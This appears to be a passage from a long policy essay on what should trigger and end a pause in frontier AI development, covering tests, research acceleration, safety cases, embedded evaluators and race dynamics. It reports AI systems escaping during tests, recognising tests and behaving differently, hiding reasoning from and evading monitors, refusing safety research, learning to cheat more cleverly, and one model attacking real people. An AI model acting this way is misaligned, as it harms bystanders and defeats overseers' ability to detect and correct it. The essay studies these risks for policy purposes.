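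Such a result is much better grounds for a halt than the number of operations in a training run. Using it also lets a company keep working on a model that is excellent at mathematics but no help to a terrorist. But the company needs a finished or nearly finished model to test, and someone could steal that model, or it might break out during the tests, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Cheaper tests replace the volunteers with exam questions. For a time, companies could argue that a model that couldn't answer basic questions about laboratory work could hardly help anyone build a weapon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explains how this argument began to fail. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about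 79% for human experts with internet access.

A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model is safe in that respect, but a high score shows much less, since many people who pass biology exams couldn't make a weapon. Once models pass every inexpensive test, testers can no longer rule danger out, a problem that *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* discusses at length. A strict rule would then halt nearly every new model, while a lenient one would let companies continue until someone had shown actual harm.

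These tests can also understate a model's abilities if testers give it poor tools or too little time, and a company that hopes for a low result has little reason to try harder. Some models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Testers also can't look for the unforeseen dangers that worry Krueger, which is why Pachocki wants a general measure as well.

### The speed of AI research

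The last possible trigger is the rate at which AI speeds up its own development. When that rate rises, models reach every other threshold sooner than planned.

Anthropic publishes the share of its research and development that Claude leads. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) puts this share at 26% in August and reports that Claude took part in some way in more than 90% of the work. The figure is available quickly, but it depends on what counts as leading. A company could keep its figure down by having an employee formally approve each of the model's decisions.

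METR tried to measure the effect on progress instead. Its researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to scores for unreleased models, training and compute data, records of how algorithms had improved, and staff surveys. They also conducted about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz, who quotes their report at length, notes that in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

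In its main calculation, METR found that the capability scores of Anthropic's best models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering evidence outside the scores, METR thinks the true speed-up is about twofold but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

Faster progress doesn't prove that AI caused the speedup. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though this share is very uncertain and other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. So far, AI has mostly helped by assisting people and has made few fully independent contributions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says staff using the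 best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight. They came from informal polls, and someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

The estimate of 1.9 may be too high. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. However, automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop this within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation.

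Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could remove anything confidential from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish admitted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it free use of their models, and that METR's researchers disagreed on some points.

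Anthropic's responsible scaling policy already contains a threshold of this kind, called "dramatic acceleration". Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it, based on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report. McCandlish, who is in charge of applying the policy, promised that the company would publish its own analysis of whether it had crossed the threshold.

The case shows how hard it would be to stop a company on this evidence. If the rule had been to halt when AI research doubled in speed, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would not have settled whether the company had to halt. Waiting for more certainty would mean waiting for more models, each of which could speed up the next. METR's estimate also depended on access that no outsider normally has. Anthropic's own earlier estimate was 1.7, based on a slightly older set of models that excluded the newest unreleased ones.

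### How high to set the threshold

If the threshold is too low, companies will have to stop work on harmless models. They and the public will lose the benefits of those models, and each false alarm will make the next pause harder to defend. If the threshold is too high, a company may build a dangerous model before it has to stop.

A simple rule shows how to weigh the two. Let an unnecessary pause cost 1 unit and a missed danger cost *H* units, and assume that pausing prevents the harm. If the chance that the model is dangerous is *p*, pausing is worthwhile when

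*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *H*).

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, companies should pause at a 1% chance of danger. If it is nine times as bad, they should pause at 10%. Two people can therefore agree about a model's test results and still want different thresholds. Under the 1% rule, 99 out of 100 pauses made right at the threshold will be unnecessary. If people would tolerate only two or three unnecessary pauses, each one does more harm than it seems to, and the threshold should be higher.

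A safety margin is the distance between the capability level that people think is dangerous and the lower level at which a company must stop. It has to cover how much models improve between tests, how wrong the tests might be, and how much more a model could do later with better tools. The following numbers are illustrative. Anthropic's capability scores used to rise by about 13.6 points a year, and 1.9 times that speed is about 26 points a year. With tests every three months, a model could gain 6.5 points between them. Adding 3 points for errors in the score and 5 for better tools gives a margin of 14.5 points, so the company should stop nearly seven months before it would reach the dangerous level at this pace.

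Faster progress calls for a larger margin. If the pace doubled again, models would gain 13 points between tests, and the margin would have to grow to 21 points unless the company tested more often. Secrecy about unreleased models also calls for a larger margin. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best unreleased model in November scored 186.3, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, its best public model. An agency that tested only public models would need to add about 7 points to its margin or get access to the unreleased ones.

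Adding a margin is straightforward when people know roughly where the danger begins, but for many abilities they don't, as the sudden results in mathematics showed. In such cases it makes more sense to use easy early measurements to decide when to look closely. For example, a company could report its planned compute and measure loss throughout pretraining. If loss fell by a large amount, the company would have to stop for an inspection, and the results of tests on the trained model would then determine whether the halt should continue.

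How a government combines the measures matters as much as which ones it picks. Suppose two independent tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. Halting when a model fails either test would miss only 4% of dangerous models but stop 19% of safe ones. Halting only when a model fails both would stop just 1% of safe models but miss 36% of dangerous ones. With real tests, halting on either failure would miss more than 4% of dangerous models, because a model that can hide an ability in one test can probably hide it in the other.

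## What should end a pause

The trigger for a threshold pause determines whether a company has to stop. The exit condition, meaning the evidence of safety the company must produce before resuming, determines how long the pause lasts and whether anyone is safer afterwards. If the pause ends on a fixed date, the company can resume with the problem unsolved. If it ends when managers feel ready, news of a rival's progress may make them feel ready sooner.

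Anthropic has set only a loose condition for ending its current delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company will postpone training its next model beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. It will also hold back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. Both are good reasons to wait, but Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory. Unless it publishes a standard beforehand, outsiders won't be able to tell in January whether it met that standard or lowered it.

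### Three standards of evidence

Suppose a company has paused because its newest model can do most AI research. If the model is misaligned, it might sabotage safety experiments or train its successors to share its aims. The company wants to start using the model, and the evidence it needs depends on the standard it has to meet.

The weakest standard for ending a pause is that nobody has found evidence of danger. The company would give the model realistic research tasks, look for sabotage and resume if it found none. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues describe tests of this kind that they ran for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. They tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and confirmed no cases of sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help with safety research. Open refusal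 is much less dangerous than sabotage, but it would still be a problem for a company that relied on AI to do its safety work.

A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be almost 1 in 1,000. A model that did most of a company's research might complete a million tasks, and at that rate it would sabotage nearly 1,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work.

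Tests before use can miss behaviour that takes time to appear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using the model widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

A stronger standard requires evidence that the safeguards would work even if the model were misaligned. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* treats this as a question of control, meaning whether a developer's own agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. The developer could plant acts of sabotage in the model's work and count how many its monitors found. If they found all of 60 varied attempts, the same formula would put the share they miss below about 5%, but only for attempts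 like the ones the testers thought of. Sabotaged research may also be harder to recognise than a break-in, because a flawed experiment can look like an honest mistake.

The most demanding standard is a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is below a stated level. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and other dangerous installations. The company would list the ways the research model could cause a catastrophe, give evidence on how likely each step is, and specify which findings would make the argument fail.

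Take one such path, with illustrative numbers. There is a 10% chance that the model would try to sabotage safety research, a 5% chance that monitors would miss the sabotage, and a 10% chance that what they missed would lead to a catastrophe. The risk is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005,

or 1 in 2,000. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the model passes on this path. If the monitors would really miss 30% of the sabotage, the risk is 3 in 1,000 and the model fails. A model that wanted to sabotage its work would choose moments when monitors were likely to miss it, so the company can't estimate that number from how often they catch ordinary mistakes.

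Anthropic has published arguments with a similar structure. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes specific paths to harm, then gives evidence from earlier models, from the monitoring of training and from tests of relevant abilities, such as keeping secrets. In February 2026, the company had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from research automated by Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model. METR (2026) reviewed that argument, wrote a second version that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, and published both. A decision to end a pause would need this kind of exchange. It would also need a numerical estimate of the risk, because nobody can compare "very low" with a limit. A company couldn't reuse an argument about Opus 4.6 for a model that can do most AI research.

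### Who has to prove it, and who decides

When the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. When testers could not determine whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, OpenAI released it. If OpenAI had needed to prove the model was safe, it could not have released it on the same evidence.

It makes sense for the developer to bear the burden of proof, since it knows the most about the model and profits from using it. But showing that something will not happen can require far more evidence than showing that it might. One compromise is to require more evidence when the stakes are higher. A company might need only clean test results to resume work on a model that helps its programmers, but a full safety case for one that could run the research by itself.

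Somebody also has to judge the evidence. The company can do this fastest and with the most information, but it also has an interest in resuming. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice in time, and asks him for a much better safety case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed to slow down.

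Amodei's proposed law would allow licensed auditors to do the compulsory testing. They would be more independent, because an auditor that needs a government licence has a reason to be strict, whereas one that a company hires by choice may worry about losing the next contract. But few such auditors exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposals for regulation specify the limits on state law much more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. Policymakers would have to create much of this assessment system themselves.

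A government body could make the decision binding on a company that disagreed. Third Way, a Washington think tank, proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing agency, now called CAISSI, do this. The agency would let safer models through and stop those with unacceptable risks. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Officials could prolong or end a pause for political reasons. The defined procedure that Amodei wants would help if it made them publish their reasons and let companies appeal.

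These judges can share the work. The company could write the safety case, and outsiders with access to its records could check the facts. An agency could then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, since scientists can estimate a risk but how much of it the public should bear is a political question.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators confirm that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. According to The Indian Express, they have desks, badges and company laptops, and can check at the level of "nuts and bolts" whether the company does what it claims. If a company says during a pause that it has repaired a faulty training environment, the evaluators can inspect the environment to check.

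The model for this is banking. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, so regulators put examiners inside it to spot dangerous bets early. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic draws this comparison and admits that it is imperfect. An important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change course, while evaluators at an AI company can only publish what they find. Large banks also get whole teams of resident examiners, who have decades of established practice behind them. Anthropic has six evaluators, and in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier company.

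Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. METR's report on how fast AI is speeding up the company's research came out of its work there. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong and to own no shares in the company they assess. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

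OpenAI began with a smaller trial. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not reveal where OpenAI had removed information. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes. A good condition for ending a pause would require evaluators to check such fixes.

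OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a larger programme on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them or their successors. They will study whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes narrower tasks for three other organisations. Goodfire will examine models during training, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

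The two main arrangements differ considerably, going by the accounts in NDTV, Clubic and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Information | About what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Relevant code, data, logs and unfinished models, within the models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to |
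| Conversations | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague who works on risk | Only employees whom OpenAI has authorised |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can remove narrow categories of information, and METR can dispute this in public | Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

OpenAI may also withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to withhold it just for being unfavourable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme "much more restrictive" than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise. OpenAI presents the programme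 as meeting its commitments under a White House accord.

Neither arrangement gives an outsider a say in when a pause ends. The closest either comes is Transluce's plan to study, in 2027, how OpenAI uses test results to decide that a model is ready for release. Both companies also choose their own evaluators. This matters little while the findings are easy to accept, but a company under pressure to resume could choose a more lenient reviewer.

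### When models suspect a test

Every standard relies on evidence about how a model behaves, and that evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI report published on 2 December 2026, found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, can leave things out of their written reasoning when told to, and more often get past monitors that see only their actions.

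The models also consider whether someone is testing them. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of the runs in one test before its release. A model can consider the possibility without believing it, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, but testers can't easily tell whether it does. UK AISI still finds monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

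Redwood Research concludes that if models are good enough at evading detection, we should not expect an alignment assessment to catch even thorough misalignment. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes the test. If a misaligned model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2%. If a misaligned model can recognise the test and would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%.

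A company that wants to end a pause should not be able to dismiss a bad result by saying that the model knew it was in a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a July incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of failed alignment even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

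More realistic tests help. Souly and colleagues built coding sessions so much like real ones that all four models they tested did little better than chance at telling them apart. Those models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers keep models' reasoning readable, standardise access for outside evaluators and strengthen safeguards after release. METR also recommends that evaluators analyse the developer's internal incidents and check whether training hid signs of worse misalignment. Otherwise, a company might train away the behaviour its tests detect without fixing the cause.

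If a pause could end merely because nobody had found evidence of danger, it would end sooner for a model that was better at hiding that evidence. A safety case can at least account for this, because the company would have to estimate how well its model can recognise tests and hide its reasoning, and give less weight to clean test results as those abilities grew.

### If nobody can meet the standard

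Under responsible scaling policies, a company pauses until it has the right safeguards. A supporter of the 2023 letter objected that this wording implies the pause will be temporary. Developers may at some point not know how to make the next generation safe, and doing so may not even be possible. A company that pauses alone until it believes it can safely continue also remains under the competitive pressure that made it hurry. On this view, a developer should have to show outsiders that going further is safe, and should stay paused for as long as it can't.

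Paul Christiano's recent lectures strengthen the objection. He was head of safety at the US government's AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that none of the available remedies for models that cheat and lie to get high scores is reliable yet. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He leans towards slowing down now and staying slow until security and oversight are good enough for people to stop at the critical moment. People could meet that condition before solving alignment, because it requires only that they be able to stop again.

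The opposite danger is that an unreachable standard turns a pause into a ban. Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, so a rule that demanded zero risk would never let anyone resume. A rule that required a complete understanding of a large model's inner workings would also keep everyone from resuming, at least for now. Companies that saw no way to pass would have little reason to pay for safety research and a strong reason to fight or evade the rule. People who favour a ban can argue for one openly, as Sanders and Casar do, but legislators who voted for a pause would have grounds to complain if they got a ban instead.

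A workable standard would set a tolerable level of risk, above zero, before the tests began. It would also need to limit the total risk from a series of models as well as the risk from each one. If each new model is allowed a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, 20 models could together carry a risk of about 2%.

It could also let companies resume in stages. The Institute for Security and Technology wants less reliance on a single test before deployment and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and authorisation that companies have to renew. An agency might first let the model that can do most AI research run experiments designed by people, with complete records, and only after monitors had caught all 60 planted acts of sabotage. Permission could last three months, and the company could renew or widen it only if embedded evaluators confirmed that the company had reported every incident.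 The company would lose permission if the model deliberately evaded a safeguard.

Such a scheme would produce evidence from real work, where a model is less likely to treat its task as a test, but some of the danger would return before anyone had a full safety case. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the model could do at each stage before someone stopped it. The agency should also have to answer applications by a deadline and explain each refusal, so that companies know what to fix. If no company had qualified after a year or two, legislators would have to decide whether to lower the standard or accept that the pause was in effect a ban.

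## Competition between companies

A company that pauses until it can prove its model safe may fall behind one that doesn't. Joe Benton, who has left a safety team at Anthropic, says many safety researchers he knows feel caught between stopping and continuing. According to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, they fear that if their company stops, less conscientious people will take over, and that if it continues, they may help cause enormous harm.

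### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

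A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A financial motive can have the same effect as hostility, since a company may lose a lot of money when a competitor wins, even if the competitor's AI is safe.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε* ÷ *µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But it would have won anyway with probability 1 ÷ *n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

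*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its own safety level, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
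|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every row, and reducing enmity makes it safer or leaves it the same. More surprisingly, information can increase the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the leader always wins, but it cuts its precautions until the runner-up no longer has a reason to compete. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so with *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

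However, extra teams can make the race safer when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. When capability and enmity are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own, though Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own.

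In the model, only one team wins, teams decide only once, and every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real developers disagree about the risk, and those who think it is small have the least reason to slow down. I would therefore use the model to show how companies that all want to avoid a disaster can still choose a high chance of one, and would not read its percentages as forecasts.

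The number of serious competitors is disputed. In September 2026, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated progress at the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. Google's release of strong models over the next two months suggests that there were more than two serious competitors. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity between them through joint projects, shared discoveries and common aims.

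Their result about information complicates the case for threshold pauses, because enforcing a threshold requires someone to know how capable each company's models are. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses in the autumn of 2026, they also told each other how close the race was. A regulator or an auditor could hold such figures without passing them on, but secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. The model also leaves out information about safety. A company that could see its rival taking proper precautions might be less afraid of losing to it.

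### When it helps for one company to pause

Suppose that a careful developer is about to build human-level AI with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A pause would cut its risk to 10%, but a less careful rival, whose AI would carry a 30% risk, might overtake it in the meantime. If the chance of being overtaken is *q*, the total risk with a pause is

(1 − *q*) × 10% + *q* × 30% = 10% + *q* × 20%.

This is below 20% only if *q* is below one half. More generally, the pause lowers the total risk if

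*q* < (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*c* − *b*),

where *a* is the developer's risk without a pause, *b* is its risk with one and *c* is the rival's risk.

| Developer's risk without and with a pause | Rival's risk | The pause helps if the chance of being overtaken is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 20%, 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 20%, 10% | 60% | 20% |
| 20%, 18% | 30% | 17% |

A careful company should therefore be more willing to pause when its rivals are careful too, and when it has a good plan for using the time. These figures assume that the company was certain to win without a pause. If the rival already had a 30% chance of winning, the total risk without a pause would be 23%, and pausing would lower the risk as long as the rival's chance of winning stayed below 65%.

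A company's chance of being overtaken depends on how long it pauses relative to its lead. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, Amodei said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he called Anthropic's six-week postponement "very substantial" for that reason. If the lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to six months, a rival would overtake during a six-week pause about 23% of the time, and the pause would have to cut the developer's risk from 20% to below 17% to be worthwhile. Under the same assumption, a company that paused alone for a year would always be overtaken, and its pause would raise the total risk from 20% to 30%.

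So the extra year or two that Amodei wants can't come from one company acting alone, unless its rivals are at least as safe. If both companies paused for the same length of time, the careful one would keep its lead and the total risk would fall to 10%. Much of the argument since 2023 has been about how to get companies to pause together, starting with promises that each made individually.

### The first promises

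Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, from September 2023, grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for increasingly capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy's promise to pause covered both development and deployment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the idea, argued for it in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023). He thought AI developers were not ready to work with very powerful systems and would have to pause at some point unless their safeguards improved. But he judged the risk at that time low enough that a company could justify continuing if it had a good plan for noticing and reacting to danger. A published policy would let outsiders examine that plan. It would also create urgency, because staff would know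 which safeguards they had to finish to avoid a pause.

Christiano did not want these policies to replace regulation. He expected that some companies would never adopt them and others would lack proper oversight, and he thought the public should demand more safety than developers would offer. He supported voluntary policies partly because he thought they would make laws easier to write and pass. He agreed that a lasting worldwide pause that also covered the production of some chips would lower the risk further. The effects of a pause on large training runs in the West alone were less certain, since work might move to countries with laxer rules and developers might later use better hardware to catch up quickly.

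Christiano claimed that a very good policy, well implemented, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. One reader called this wild and forecast that even a strong international treaty would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%, since alignment might be too hard for a few years of extra work to matter. Christiano replied that his tenfold figure assumed international regulation, and that a good policy would lead to a much longer pause if alignment turned out to be extremely hard. His estimate is therefore weak evidence about promises that companies make and enforce by themselves. He also conceded that a tenfold cut might leave private companies imposing a 1% risk of extinction, which people could reasonably refuse to call responsible.

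Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe thought responsible scaling policies did harm. Leahy runs Conjecture, the AI safety company that had objected to using up the overhang. The two claimed that many people who endorsed the policies privately believed a saner world would stop developing human-level AI at once. They said these people were lying by praising the policies more loudly than they stated this belief, which gave the impression that development could acceptably continue. Companies could then present a moratorium as the extreme option. Leahy and Gabe also complained that politicians and investors had told them they were a small minority even among people worried about AI.

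Several readers objected to the accusation. One pointed out that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15, because it is more likely to pass, without deceiving anyone. I think that is right, and Christiano stated openly in his essay that a global pause would be safer. Leahy and Gabe's political argument was stronger, because a legislator who hears that companies have a plan for scaling responsibly may well see less need to stop them.

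Another reader, explaining why critics distrusted the policies, wrote that a company that had just accepted a promise of $4 billion from Amazon would be tempted to say its models hadn't reached the next level. But in May 2025, because of the risk of biological weapons, Anthropic switched on its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models, and it says it has done so where it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic could afford these safeguards and keep selling its models, so adopting them didn't test whether it would accept a long halt.

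At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. A company that couldn't keep a model's risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy that model. This was a promise to pause, with no exception for a company whose rivals continued. But it was voluntary, and the companies set their own thresholds and judged their own compliance.

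### What the promises say now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The old version committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever anyone else did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it won't promise to do alone. Its own plans include better security, alignment assessments of its models, and central records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of trouble. It also publishes regular risk reports.

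Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, it had expected thresholds to produce clear evidence that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its models often ended up in a "zone of ambiguity", where tests could show neither that they were dangerous nor that they were safe. One laboratory trial on biological risks took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible", and thought that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

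PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan told Time unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is the break-even argument without numbers, and it holds when rivals are close and much less careful. It fails when the pausing company has a long lead or its competitors are similarly careful.

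Anthropic has therefore made its promises to delay depend on what it knows about its rivals. The promises apply only to "highly capable" models. Roughly, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
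|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
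| Anything else | No fixed promise, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row worries people most. Anthropic has not promised to stop in a close race with at least one careless competitor. It also has not promised to stop when it can't tell how careful its competitors are, because the first two promises require clear or strong evidence, which is hard to get about a rival's unreleased models.

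This already matters if Cotra is right that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The policy defines this as a doubling of the rate of progress, where AI's own contribution could plausibly explain the doubling. In July Anthropic excluded cases in which AI only kept progress from slowing down. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November that the company had activated part of its policy. But Anthropic's promise to wait applies when it is clearly in the lead, and would not bind it while American rivals are only months behind. The policy allows but doesn't require the delays Anthropic announced in November.

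People disagree about whether the revision broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, says the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post admits that readers could easily have got the impression that the commitments were binding. A commenter replied that the old text plainly presented the commitment as unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change. Both can be right. Anthropic was free to revise its policy, but a promise does little to reassure rivals if the company can revise it when it becomes hard to keep.

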